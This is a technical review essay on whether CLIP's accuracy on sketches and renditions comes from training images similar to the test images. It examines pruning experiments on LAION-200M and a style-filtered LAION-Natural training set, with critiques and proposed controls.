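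Udandarao and colleagues also tried to rule out similarity as the explanation for their result. They removed the 50 million images closest to ImageNet-Val from LAION-200M, the deduplicated version of LAION-400M, and trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially but still rose with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so the trend doesn't depend on having the very closest images. However, they chose which images to remove by similarity to ImageNet-Val alone and then averaged accuracy over 17 classification sets, so images in the other sets may have kept close neighbours. Common concepts probably still had closer neighbours than rare ones after the pruning, too. Frequency and similarity could therefore each explain part of the trend attributed to the other.

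The similarities also come from a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, which may share weaknesses with the model being tested. If both represent an unusual drawing badly, the model measuring similarity may find no close neighbour for it, and the model being tested may misclassify it. Measuring similarity with an encoder such as DINOv2, which was trained on other data, would make such shared errors less likely.

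### Removing the nearest or the farthest images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the effect of similarity on accuracy more directly, by changing the training data. They ranked every image in LAION-200M by its similarity to the closest image in a chosen test set. They then removed 50, 100 or 150 million images, starting with the most similar (near-pruning), starting with the least similar (far-pruning) or at random.

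They did the near- and far-pruning once for ImageNet-Sketch and once for ImageNet-Val. With the three random subsets, this made 15 training sets. They trained a new CLIP ViT-B/32 for 32 passes over each set, which takes several days on eight A100 GPUs.

Random pruning is needed for comparison because a smaller training set lowers accuracy by itself. It also means less training, since 32 passes over 50 million images is 1.6 billion images processed, compared with 6.4 billion for the full LAION-200M. A near-pruned model and a randomly pruned one of the same size get the same amount of training and differ only in which images they were trained on.

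Accuracy on the chosen test set fell quickly as near-pruning shrank the training set, and near-pruned models did worse than models trained on random or far-pruned subsets of the same size. Far-pruning did not lower accuracy until it had removed more than half the images. With 100 million images left, accuracy was slightly higher than with all 200 million (62.8% versus 62.1% on ImageNet-Val, and 50.2% versus 48.6% on ImageNet-Sketch). Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that the dissimilar images act more like noise. The gains are small and have no error bars, so it is safer to conclude that those images contributed little to these two scores.

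The effect depended on which test set guided the pruning. Near-pruning by ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on sketches and renditions more than near-pruning by ImageNet-Val did, while near-pruning by ImageNet-Val lowered it more on ImageNet-Val, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. With far-pruning, these differences were reversed.

### Does near-pruning just remove the best images?

Web data includes many logos, banners and screenshots with useless captions. An image close to ImageNet-Val is more likely to be a clear photograph of one object, perhaps with a caption that names it. Near-pruning could therefore lower accuracy because it removes the most informative training pairs, which would help on any test, rather than because it removes images that resemble ImageNet-Val.

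To check whether near-pruning simply removed the best images, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and SVHN, house numbers photographed from the street. Neither looks much like ImageNet's photographs or sketches. If near-pruning did remove the best images, near-pruned models should also do worse than far-pruned ones at reading digits. Instead, the far-pruned models often did worse. This makes sense if the images least like ImageNet's include many pictures of text and numbers.

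The check rules out the possibility that images fall on a single scale of quality and near-pruning always removes the best ones. It doesn't show that the removed images matter because they resemble particular test images. The removed images could still be the best for learning about objects in general, while pictures of signs and documents are best for learning about digits.

### A subset of 100 million images

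Because far-pruning had succeeded, Mayilvahanan and colleagues built a single training set for all six tests by keeping the 100 million images in LAION-200M that were most similar to any image in the test sets. A CLIP model trained on this subset had an average accuracy of 50.71%, compared with 51.09% for one trained on LAION-400M.

| Training set | Images (millions) | Val | Sketch | R | A | V2 | ObjectNet | Average |
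|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 400 | 62.9 | 49.4 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 55.1 | 43.9 | 51.09 |
| LAION-200M | 200 | 62.1 | 48.6 | 72.6 | 21.7 | 54.2 | 44.8 | 50.67 |
| Far-pruned by all six test sets | 100 | 62.8 | 49.2 | 72.3 | 21.6 | 54.7 | 43.6 | 50.71 |
| Far-pruned by ImageNet-Val | 100 | 62.8 | 47.5 | 70.4 | 21.7 | 54.4 | 43.7 | 50.07 |
| Far-pruned by ImageNet-Sketch | 100 | 62.3 | 50.2 | 72.7 | 20.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | 50.44 |
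| Far-pruned by all six, without deduplicating first | 100 | 61.9 | 48.1 | 70.1 | 19.4 | 53.1 | 39.3 | 48.67 |
| SemDeDup | 100 | 52.2 | 41.7 | 67.1 | 16.7 | 45.0 | 39.6 | 43.70 |

Skipping the deduplication lowered accuracy by about two points on average and by more than four on ObjectNet. The duplicates probably took the place of other useful images.

The seven-point lead over SemDeDup is less impressive than it looks. SemDeDup can halve a training set with almost no loss in performance, but cutting LAION-400M to about a quarter of its size must also remove many pictures that aren't duplicates. A random sample of 100 million images from LAION-200M would be a fairer comparison for the far-pruned subset.

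SemDeDup also chooses which training images to keep without using the test images, whereas far-pruning relies on them. Far-pruning doesn't use the test labels, but it still fits the training data to the images on which the model will be scored, so the scores no longer show how well the recipe would work on a new task. The digit results show that a model can keep its accuracy on ImageNet's test sets while losing skills that those sets don't measure. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore offer the subset as a tool for studying why CLIP generalises, not as an alternative to ordinary pruning methods. It is useful for such studies because retraining on its 100 million images takes half as much computation as retraining on LAION-200M.

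They also suggest that the subset can be considered to contain all the data points that affect performance on these tests, but the results don't establish that. The subsets chosen using ImageNet-Val or ImageNet-Sketch alone have averages within 0.7 points of the average for the subset chosen using all six sets, so there may be many sufficient subsets of this size. An image outside the subset could also affect performance even if other images make up for its absence.

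Developers can select training data to suit a benchmark without using its test images, for example by choosing data that resembles the benchmark's training images. *InfCLIP* (2026) compares several methods for choosing 5% of a pool of training pairs. One of them, ImageFilter, is probably the filter from *DATACOMP* that keeps images resembling ImageNet's training photographs. It raised accuracy on ImageNet from 4.9% with a random choice to 12.9%, but accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch stayed just under 2%. Here too, selecting for one kind of picture improved accuracy much more on that kind than on another.

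### What pruning on this scale removes

The pruning experiments show that CLIP's accuracy depends on training images similar to the test images. They can't show how much of the effect comes from near-duplicates, because even the smallest pruning removes a quarter of the training data, or 50 million images. That is almost 1,000 for every image in ImageNet-Sketch. If each of the 1,553 sketches with near-duplicates had ten copies in LAION-200M, those copies would make up 0.03% of what near-pruning removes.

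Most of the rest must be different pictures, many of them of the same subjects. Near-pruning by ImageNet-Sketch could remove other artists' drawings of retrievers, then photographs of retrievers, and then pictures of other dogs, along with their captions. A model trained without most of the pairs that have "retriever" in the caption is unlikely to learn what the word means, and will do badly on retrievers in any style.

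The retraining by Udandarao and colleagues supports this reading. They removed the 50 million images closest to ImageNet-Val, and results worsened on other test sets too. Average accuracy fell sharply across their classification sets, which include birds, aircraft, food and satellite images, and so did performance at matching photographs with captions.

An experiment must remove far fewer images, and choose them more selectively, to separate the effect of losing images very similar to the test images from the effect of losing whole subjects. The 8.3 million images that are highly similar to ImageNet-Sketch are about a sixth of the number removed in the smallest near-pruning.

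## Retraining CLIP without its most similar training images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also ran a more selective experiment. For each test image, they removed only the training images that were closer to it than any image in ImageNet's training set, then retrained CLIP on the rest. Its accuracy fell by 5 points on sketches and 3 on renditions. If the removed images were the main reason CLIP did well on sketches and renditions, its accuracy should have fallen to about the level of a model trained on ImageNet.

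### The pruning rule

Each test image's threshold is its nearest-neighbour similarity to ImageNet's training set, $s_{\text{IN}}(t)$. Deleting every LAION image that exceeds the threshold of at least one test image leaves

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{pruned}} = \{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{LAION}} : s(t,x) \le s_{\text{IN}}(t) \text{ for every } t \in \mathcal{T}\}$$

Suppose the test set has two sketches, one of a retriever and one of a teapot, and LAION has three images. The closest ImageNet image has a similarity of 0.66 to the retriever and 0.55 to the teapot.

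| LAION image | Retriever sketch (threshold 0.66) | Teapot sketch (threshold 0.55) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing of another retriever | 0.80 | 0.41 | deleted |
| Photograph of a retriever | 0.64 | 0.33 | kept |
| Drawing of a kettle | 0.48 | 0.58 | deleted |

The photograph stays and the kettle is removed, even though the photograph's highest similarity is 0.64 and the kettle's is only 0.58. This is because ImageNet already has an image closer to the retriever than the photograph is, but none as close to the teapot as the kettle is.

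Mayilvahanan and colleagues define the similarity gap as the set of nearest-neighbour similarities between a test set and a training set. In the example, ImageNet's similarity gap is {0.66, 0.55}. LAION's is {0.80, 0.58} before the deletions and {0.64, 0.33} after. The pruned LAION set is less similar to both sketches than ImageNet is, so a model trained on it would be at a disadvantage. Adding ImageNet's training images to the pruned set makes the two similarity gaps identical.

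Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore added ImageNet's training images to LAION-200M, each captioned "a photo of a" followed by its class name. Without these images, the mismatch would be greatest for ImageNet-Val, where 85% of the photographs are closer to an ImageNet training image than to any image in LAION-200M.

The ImageNet images make up about 0.6% of the combined set of 201 million, but adding them raised accuracy on ImageNet-Val from 62.1% to 68.7%. Accuracy on sketches rose much less, from 48.6% to 50.2%. This fits a warning in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) that training a model on a target distribution can improve its accuracy there while making it less robust to other data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also ran the whole experiment without the ImageNet images, which shows whether the results depend on them.

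Matching the similarity gaps equalises only the similarity between each test image and its closest training image. The training sets can still differ in how many images lie just below the threshold, how informative those images' captions are, and how many drawings each set contains.

### Results

The researchers pruned the combined set once for each of the six test sets and once for all six together, then trained a new ViT-B/32 on each pruned set. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

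| Pruned for | Images removed (millions) | Val | V2 | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 68.66 | 59.70 | 50.21 | 72.90 | 23.33 | 43.99 |
| ImageNet-Val | 0.38 | 68.62 | 59.47 | 49.58 | 72.74 | 23.47 | 45.08 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.27 | 68.79 | 59.84 | 50.45 | 72.58 | 23.19 | 45.33 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.34 | 68.34 | 59.52 | 44.78 | 69.35 | 22.70 | 44.12 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.74 | 68.71 | 59.60 | 46.92 | 69.48 | 23.44 | 45.08 |
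| ImageNet-A | 0.14 | 68.85 | 60.05 | 50.25 | 72.44 | 22.99 | 44.43 |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 | 68.75 | 59.37 | 50.14 | 72.82 | 22.70 | 43.73 |
| all six | 12.35 | 68.05 | 58.61 | 44.12 | 67.88 | 22.15 | 44.39 |

Removing the 8.3 million images highly similar to ImageNet-Sketch, about 4% of the data, lowered accuracy on that test set from 50.21% to 44.78%. Removing 5.7 million images for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on it from 72.90% to 69.48%. Removing the highly similar images for all six test sets at once lowered these two scores only a little further. In the experiment without the ImageNet images, accuracy fell by similar amounts, 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 4.4 on ImageNet-R.

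CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell by 5.43 points, which means it got about 2,760 fewer sketches right. Only 1,553 sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, so at least 1,200 of the losses must be on sketches without one. This is good evidence that other drawings of the same subject help CLIP.

The model pruned for ImageNet-Sketch lost only 0.3 points on ImageNet-Val. It could evidently still match photographs of retrievers and teapots to the right words, so its drop in accuracy on sketches doesn't come from pruning whole subjects out of the training data.

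For the other four test sets, accuracy changed by less than half a point when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the images highly similar to that set. This was almost inevitable for ImageNet-Val and ImageNet-V2, because few LAION images are closer to those test images than ImageNet's own training photographs are. The ObjectNet result is more informative, because about 62% of ObjectNet's photographs have a closer neighbour in LAION-200M than in ImageNet, and removing all such neighbours lowered accuracy by only 0.26 points.

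Some of the loss also seems to have little to do with particular test images. Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.6 points, about as much as pruning for ImageNet-R itself. The two lists of removed images can share at most 2.8 million, because more overlap would make the combined list shorter than 12.35 million. Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch therefore left at least 3 million of the images highly similar to ImageNet-R in the training set. Accuracy on ImageNet-R still fell as much partly because it includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. Another likely reason is that drawings help CLIP with renditions in general, even when they aren't especially close to any rendition in the test.

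### No repeated runs and no random control

Mayilvahanan and colleagues don't report repeated runs of any model, probably because of the cost, as the two versions of the experiment already required 16 models. Without repeats, readers could mistake random variation between training runs for an effect of pruning.

However, some of the models can substitute for repeated training runs. Pruning for ImageNet-Val, V2, A or ObjectNet removes at most 0.2% of the training images and should hardly affect accuracy on sketches or renditions. Across those four models and the unpruned one, accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points on sketches and 0.2 points on renditions. In the version without ImageNet's images, the standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.3 points. Losses of 3 to 5 points are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

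Random variation between training runs could plausibly explain the changes on ObjectNet. In the version without ImageNet's images, all seven pruned models scored 1.4 to 2.6 points lower than the unpruned model, including one that had lost only 0.07% of its data. In the version with those images, six of the seven scored higher than the unpruned model. ObjectNet scores apparently vary by a point or more between runs, so these experiments can't detect small effects on ObjectNet.

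There is also no control in which the researchers removed 8.3 million images at random. Their random pruning started at 50 million images. This matters less than it might seem. Suppose that halving the training set at random costs 5 points on sketches and that accuracy changes with the logarithm of the set's size. Removing 4% at random would then cost

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{1}{0.96} \approx 0.3 \text{ points,}$$

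a small part of the observed 5.4.

A more useful control would remove 8.3 million drawings chosen at random from those below the thresholds. If accuracy on sketches also fell by about 5 points, the loss would come from having fewer drawings, not from losing the ones closest to the test images. The results for ImageNet-R hint that this might happen.

Researchers could also use the existing models to compare how much accuracy falls on different sketches. About 2.5% of the sketches, or 1,300, have no LAION-200M image closer than their ImageNet neighbour, while others have hundreds. If highly similar images help CLIP with the particular sketches they resemble, accuracy should fall most on the sketches that lost the most neighbours and hardly at all on those 1,300. An equal fall on both groups would suggest that CLIP had become worse at recognising drawings in general.

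### The argument from the ImageNet trend

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that highly similar images are not the main reason for CLIP's accuracy on sketches. Their argument compares the pruned model with ImageNet-trained models that are equally good on ordinary photographs:

1. After pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, the training set is no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet is.
2. The pruned model scores 68.34% on ImageNet-Val.
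3. The trend line for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch at that level.
4. The pruned model scores 44.78%, about 30 points more.
5. Highly similar images can't explain those 30 points, since the training set no longer contains any.

Before pruning, CLIP was about 36 points above the line. By this measure, highly similar images account for 5 or 6 of those points (roughly 15%).

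The predicted 14% may be too low. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) tests models that learned from ImageNet's images without using the labels until the last step. Two of them score 67% to 68% on ImageNet-Val and 18% to 19% on ImageNet-Sketch. Using 19% instead of 14% as the baseline would reduce the unexplained difference from 30 points to 26.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the line, however. The ResNet-101 scores 9 points higher than the pruned CLIP on ImageNet-Val but 17 points lower on sketches, at 27.6%. On renditions it scores 39.8%, compared with 69.5% for the CLIP model pruned for ImageNet-R. Adding ImageNet's training images doesn't explain the difference either. Without them, the pruned CLIP scores 61.6% on ImageNet-Val and 43.2% on sketches, where the line would predict less than 14%.

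The comparison also mixes several differences between CLIP and ordinary classifiers, including captions, the contrastive loss and the size of the training set. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these one at a time in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They collected the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training images and trained a CLIP model on the image-text pairs. This model followed roughly the same trend as ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so captions and the contrastive loss can't be the main cause of CLIP's lead.

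Training set size doesn't seem to be the cause either. Fang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training on a random part of a dataset lowered a model's accuracy but left its effective robustness the same. This makes it fairer to compare CLIP with models trained on the much smaller ImageNet. It also conflicts with part of Mayilvahanan and colleagues' explanation for the 30 points, that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn more general features. If Fang and colleagues are right, scale improves CLIP's accuracy on photographs and sketches together, and the difference from the line comes from the kinds of images in the data.

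### A second reference test

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, object to using the ImageNet line for CLIP at all. ImageNet-Val resembles the training data of an ImageNet model but not that of a web-trained one. CLIP's ImageNet-Val score therefore understates how well it does on data like its own training data, and the line predicts scores that are too low on other tests.

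They show that the bias can favor either kind of model. When they used ImageNet-Val as the reference, CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of image-text pairs from Flickr, looked more robust on ImageNet-V2 than models trained on ImageNet. When they used a test set drawn from YFCC as the reference instead, the ImageNet models looked more robust.

Their remedy is to predict accuracy from two reference tests at once. Let $x$ be a model's accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ its accuracy on held-out LAION images, which they labelled by matching captions to ImageNet's class names. The predicted accuracy on a shifted test is

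$$\beta(x,y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and expit is its inverse. Shi and colleagues fitted the weights $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ to 107 models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million LAION pairs, or on mixtures of the two. With ImageNet alone as the reference, the fit explained 28% of the variation in (logit-scaled) accuracy on sketches. With both references it explained 94%.

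They then applied the formula to OpenCLIP models they hadn't used to fit it. On sketches, the models' effective robustness fell from 38.9 points with one reference to -1.3 with two. On renditions, it fell from 39.8 to 7.5.

A held-out sample of LAION presumably contains drawings in about the same proportion as the training data, so a model that learned from LAION's drawings also does better on that sample. The formula then predicts good accuracy on sketches. The result suggests that CLIP's accuracy on sketches is normal for a model trained on LAION, and that the 30 points are weak evidence of any special ability to generalise. It doesn't make highly similar images a better explanation, because it can't show which LAION images are responsible for that accuracy, and the pruning experiment shows that the closest ones account for only a small part of it.

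It would be interesting to apply the formula to the pruned model. If pruning lowered the model's accuracy on sketches but not on the LAION sample, its accuracy should be about 5 points below the prediction.

### Images left just below the thresholds

The pruned LAION set is as far from each sketch as ImageNet is, but it has many more images at nearly that distance. For each remaining image, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the most similar test image and divided the similarity by that test image's threshold. They counted an image as close to the boundary if the result was above 0.9. For a sketch with a threshold of 0.65, that means a similarity between 0.585 and 0.65.

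| Test set | Near the boundary in pruned LAION-200M | Near the boundary in ImageNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Val | 2,344,086 | 531,982 | 4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,919,398 | 326,517 | 6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,859,133 | 131,087 | 68 |
| ImageNet-R | 7,376,362 | 121,160 | 61 |
| ImageNet-A | 1,118,150 | 138,975 | 8 |
| ObjectNet | 1,558,301 | 52,277 | 30 |

They say the pruned sets have 5 to 20 times as many images near the boundary as ImageNet. The ratios in the table, calculated from their counts, range from 4 to 68. The highest are for sketches and renditions, the two test sets that matter most to the argument. LAION has about 174 such images for every test sketch, while ImageNet has fewer than three. More images remain just below the sketch thresholds (8.9 million) than the pruning removed (8.3 million).

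Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this large and varied group to strongly influence CLIP's performance. If they are right, similarity could still explain much of CLIP's accuracy on sketches, through many fairly similar training images instead of a few very similar ones. The experiment rules out only the narrower claim that CLIP's accuracy depends on training images that are more similar to the test images than ImageNet's are.

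The kinds of images near the boundary may differ as well. ImageNet's closest image to a sketch of a retriever is usually a photograph of a retriever. A LAION image with the same similarity could also be a photograph, or it could be a loose drawing of another breed, from which CLIP probably learns more about drawings. The similarity score combines subject and style, so two training sets can have the same similarity gap for different reasons.

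Lowering every threshold by 10% and retraining would test this directly. For ImageNet-Sketch, this would remove a total of about 17 million images, still less than 9% of LAION-200M. If accuracy on sketches fell by only another point or two, the images near the boundary would be a poor explanation for the remaining 30 points. If it fell by 10 points, the original result would depend heavily on where the ImageNet-based thresholds happen to fall.

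### Images the pruning may have missed

The experiment uses a CLIP encoder, ViT-B/16+, to identify highly similar images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues inspected the nearest neighbours of random test images before and after pruning. They believe they removed the vast majority of highly similar images, but say they can't guarantee it. Any that the encoder missed stayed in the training set and may have helped the pruned model, which would make highly similar images look less important than they are.

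The thresholds can also be too high. Each one is the highest of about 1.3 million similarities to ImageNet photographs, so a single overestimated similarity can set it. For example, if the encoder gives a sketch and a photograph with a plain white background a similarity of 0.75, every LAION drawing with a similarity to the sketch of up to 0.75 stays in the training data, even if a person would find many of those drawings more similar to the sketch than the photograph is.

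Their check with a second CLIP encoder is only limited reassurance, because it covers the thresholds but not which LAION images each encoder would delete. Pruning with DINOv2 would be a better test. An easier test would be to show people a few hundred test sketches, each with its closest remaining LAION image and its closest ImageNet image in random order, and ask which is more similar. If people chose the LAION image much more than half the time, the similarity gaps wouldn't really match.

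The search could also have missed some images. According to Ecosyste.ms' *clip-ood* page, which reproduces the description of the researchers' code, the program keeps a fixed number of the closest LAION images for each test image and then deletes those above the threshold. If a test image has more images above its threshold than its list can hold, the extra ones stay in the training data unless they are deleted through another test image's list. Anyone repeating the experiment should check whether any list contains only images above the threshold and, if so, make the lists longer.

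The 8.3 million images that the encoder identified accounted for 5.4 points. To overturn the conclusion, the images it missed would have to account for another 26 to 30 points, about five times as much, even though the encoder ranked them as less similar. That seems unlikely, but they could easily account for a few more points.

### Larger models and other test sets

All the pruned models were ViT-B/32s, which are small by current standards. CLIP's general advantage extends to other architectures. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports that, for every architecture it covers, CLIP models trained on web data are the most robust to shifts from ImageNet, while CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet images are not robust. But this doesn't show how pruning would affect a larger model. A larger model can memorise more, which made duplicates more helpful in the study of caption graders. It might also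 learn more from ordinary photographs and so depend less on similar drawings.

As of 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the matched pruning with a larger model. The closest studies change both the method and the test. Udandarao and colleagues covered many more test sets, but they removed 50 million images at once, and they too used a ViT-B/32. Wiedmann and colleagues measured how much the performance of newer models dropped when they removed the images they had flagged in FineVision, but those were near-duplicates, not the much larger group of highly similar images.

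*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) instead proposes removing overlapping images from the tests. It reports that similar training images raise CLIP's scores on natural distribution shifts, which agrees in direction with the drop in scores on sketches and renditions after retraining.

Extending the matched pruning to other tests requires a reference training set like ImageNet and a task that CLIP does well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues considered iWildCam (wildlife photographs from camera traps) and FMoW (satellite images). They decided against both because a ViT-B/32 CLIP classifies only 7% of iWildCam and 13% of FMoW correctly, which leaves little performance to explain. They also avoided caption retrieval, because its results depend on the text as well as the image.

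Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, studied retrieval without retraining. They kept only test samples showing combinations of objects that never occur together in the training data. The frequency of each individual object in that data accurately predicted CLIP's performance on these samples. CLIP can therefore handle some new combinations by putting together things it has learned separately, at least for objects.

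CLIP might combine a subject and a style in the same way. The pruning removes drawings that closely resemble the test sketches but leaves many drawings of other things. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images left after pruning for all six test sets are renditions. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that CLIP generalises only weakly to a style when its training data lacks the tested classes in that style. Including other classes in that style brought its accuracy much closer to the best achievable. If the same is true of LAION, drawings of cats and teapots could account for a good part of the 30 points on sketches of retrievers and other subjects.

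## Training CLIP without any images in the test set's style

Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded from their pruning experiment that something other than highly similar images must explain most of CLIP's accuracy on sketches and renditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, by the same five researchers and two others, proposes that the explanation is the millions of drawings and paintings still in the pruned training set. The seven researchers trained CLIP on a set with almost no drawings or paintings. Its average accuracy on renditions was less than half that of a model trained on a random sample of the same size.

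Sample contamination means that the training data has copies of test images. Domain contamination is broader, and means that the training data has images in the test set's style, whatever those images show.

### Sorting LAION by style

The earlier study expressed doubt that anyone could fairly decide which images belong to a style. The follow-up uses texture to classify images as natural or as renditions, and labels hard cases ambiguous. An image is natural if it keeps the fine texture of real things, even if it is grainy or has a watermark, and a rendition if its textures are flat or simplified. Collages, pages of text and tattoos on a clearly visible hand are ambiguous.

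One author labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M by this rule, correcting a rough classifier's labels at a rate of 750 to 1,000 images an hour. The team used 13,000 of the images to train better classifiers, 3,000 to set their thresholds and 3,000 to test them. Two other authors relabelled those last 3,000 images, and the majority vote matched the original label for 93% of them.

The team chose two classifiers, both built on a large CLIP model. One sorts images into the three categories, and they used it to find photographs. The other estimates how much more likely an image is to be a rendition than something else. They raised each classifier's threshold until 98% of the validation images it accepted were classified correctly. The results were LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. The remaining 64% of LAION-200M went into the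 ambiguous group.

Because the thresholds are so strict, the classifiers found only 41% of the photographs and 35% of the renditions in the validation set. Just 25% of the hand-labelled images were truly ambiguous, so most of the 127 million images in the ambiguous group must be photographs and renditions that fell short of the thresholds.

The strict threshold left the researchers with only 57 million photographs to train on, when LAION-200M probably has around 100 million. It also made their counts of renditions far too low. Of the images labelled by hand, 26% were renditions, which would mean about 52 million in LAION-200M instead of 16 million. The threshold may have kept photographs of some subjects more often than others, and the researchers didn't control for this.

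Precision matters more than recall for this experiment, because drawings left in LAION-Natural could teach the model the style it isn't supposed to learn. Even at 98% precision, about a million of the 57 million images could be misclassified. Any renditions among them would make the loss of accuracy look smaller than it should.

### Renditions that survived the pruning

Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran the same classifiers on the training set that the earlier study had pruned for all six test sets. They found that 6.4% of its 187 million images were clearly renditions. That is 12 million images, though they report around 11 million. The same method found 16 million in LAION-200M, so the pruning had removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions. Because the classifier had low recall, the actual number of renditions remaining was perhaps 30 million.

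At least 0.4% of ImageNet's training images, or about 5,000, are renditions. The pruned LAION set was no closer to any test image than ImageNet is, but it had more than 2,000 times as many clear renditions.

### Accuracy without renditions

The researchers trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on LAION-Natural and another on 57 million random images from LAION-200M. They also made two mixtures of the same size by replacing some of LAION-Natural's photographs with images from LAION-Rendition.

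They tested the models on the ImageNet-based sets and on DomainNet, a collection of images of 345 classes in six styles. Some of these test sets mix photographs and renditions. In a hand-labelled sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous. The researchers therefore used their classifiers to clean the test sets, which cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five cleaned sets of photographs and seven cleaned sets of renditions.

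| Training set (57 million images) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million renditions swapped in | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million renditions swapped in | 38.58 | 42.07 |

The model trained on LAION-Natural was slightly better than the random-sample model on photographs, so it had learned what the objects look like and what they are called, but it was 22 points worse on renditions.

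This comparison would be hard to interpret without the mixtures, because LAION-Natural also lacks the ambiguous images. Some of those show a photograph and a drawing together, and might especially help CLIP learn how the two relate. But swapping in clear renditions, with no ambiguous images, restored the accuracy, so CLIP doesn't need ambiguous images to reach this level. The researchers still expect that those with elements of both styles help.

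More photographs don't seem to close the gap. The researchers repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images. At every size, the model trained only on photographs had about 0.4 times the accuracy of the random-sample model on most of the cleaned rendition sets, and about the same accuracy or better on photographs. They expect the ratio to hold for larger training sets. That is plausible, since the ratio showed no sign of changing over a 14-fold increase in size, but the largest public CLIP models were trained on billions of images.

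Cleaning the test sets makes the effect look somewhat larger. On the original sets, the LAION-Natural model scored 21.98% on renditions and the random-sample model scored 40.66%, a ratio of 0.54, compared with 0.45 on the cleaned sets. Part of the difference comes from photographs in the original rendition sets, which the LAION-Natural model could recognise. The cleaned sets may also be unusually hard for that model, because they keep only the images that a classifier labelled as renditions with the highest confidence.

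The result also changes our understanding of CLIP's effective robustness. Relative to its accuracy on ImageNet-Val, the LAION-Natural model did as well on other photographs as models trained on LAION-200M, but on renditions it was much closer to the trend for ImageNet-trained models. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that CLIP's accuracy on sketches is about normal for a model trained on LAION's mixture of images.

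CLIP does learn something about renditions from photographs, however. The LAION-Natural model averaged 17.81% accuracy on these tests, while random guessing would score at most 0.5% on any of them. The researchers also added renditions to fixed sets of photographs, and models with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. Their advice on the best mixture is inconsistent. In the text they recommend between one and three photographs per rendition, but in a figure caption they recommend between one and three renditions per photograph.

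### Reconciling the two experiments

The measurements in the two studies are compatible because the experiments removed very different images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues nonetheless present their result as a direct challenge to the earlier study.

| | Pruning for all six test sets | Training on LAION-Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed | those closer to some test image than any ImageNet image is | everything that isn't clearly a photograph |
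| Share of LAION-200M removed | 6% | 72% |
| Clear renditions left | about 12 million | almost none |
| Compared with | the unpruned set | a random sample of the same size |
| Loss of accuracy | 5 to 6 points on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch | 22 points on average over seven rendition sets |

Training on LAION-Natural shows that CLIP needs drawings of some kind in its training data, but the pruning shows that it doesn't need the ones closest to the test sketches. Both can be true because the renditions that remained after pruning could largely replace those removed. Near-duplicates therefore explain little of CLIP's score on renditions, while the presence of the style explains roughly half of it. The LAION-Natural result contradicts the idea that CLIP learned to handle renditions mainly from the size and variety of its data, rather than from renditions in particular.

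Subtracting one percentage from another doesn't show how much each cause contributes to CLIP's score, because the test sets differ and the LAION-Natural models were trained on less than a third as many images as the models in the pruning experiment.

Pruning with a lower similarity threshold couldn't replace a style filter, because similarity also depends on the subject. Suppose a photograph of a retriever has a similarity of 0.64 to its closest test sketch, while a cartoon of a dragon has a similarity of only 0.45 to its closest, because the test set has no dragons. A threshold low enough to delete the cartoon would also delete the photograph. Removing most drawings this way would therefore also remove many of the photographs from which CLIP learns the tested subjects.

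A style filter can't replace a search for near-duplicates either. It would delete the dragon and keep the retriever, but it would also keep every copied photograph from ImageNet-Val. An auditor who wants to know whether a test is new to a model has to check for both copies and style. The style check can take fairly little work, since labelling 2,000 random training images by hand would be enough to estimate a share of 26% to within about 2 points, without the low recall of a strict classifier.

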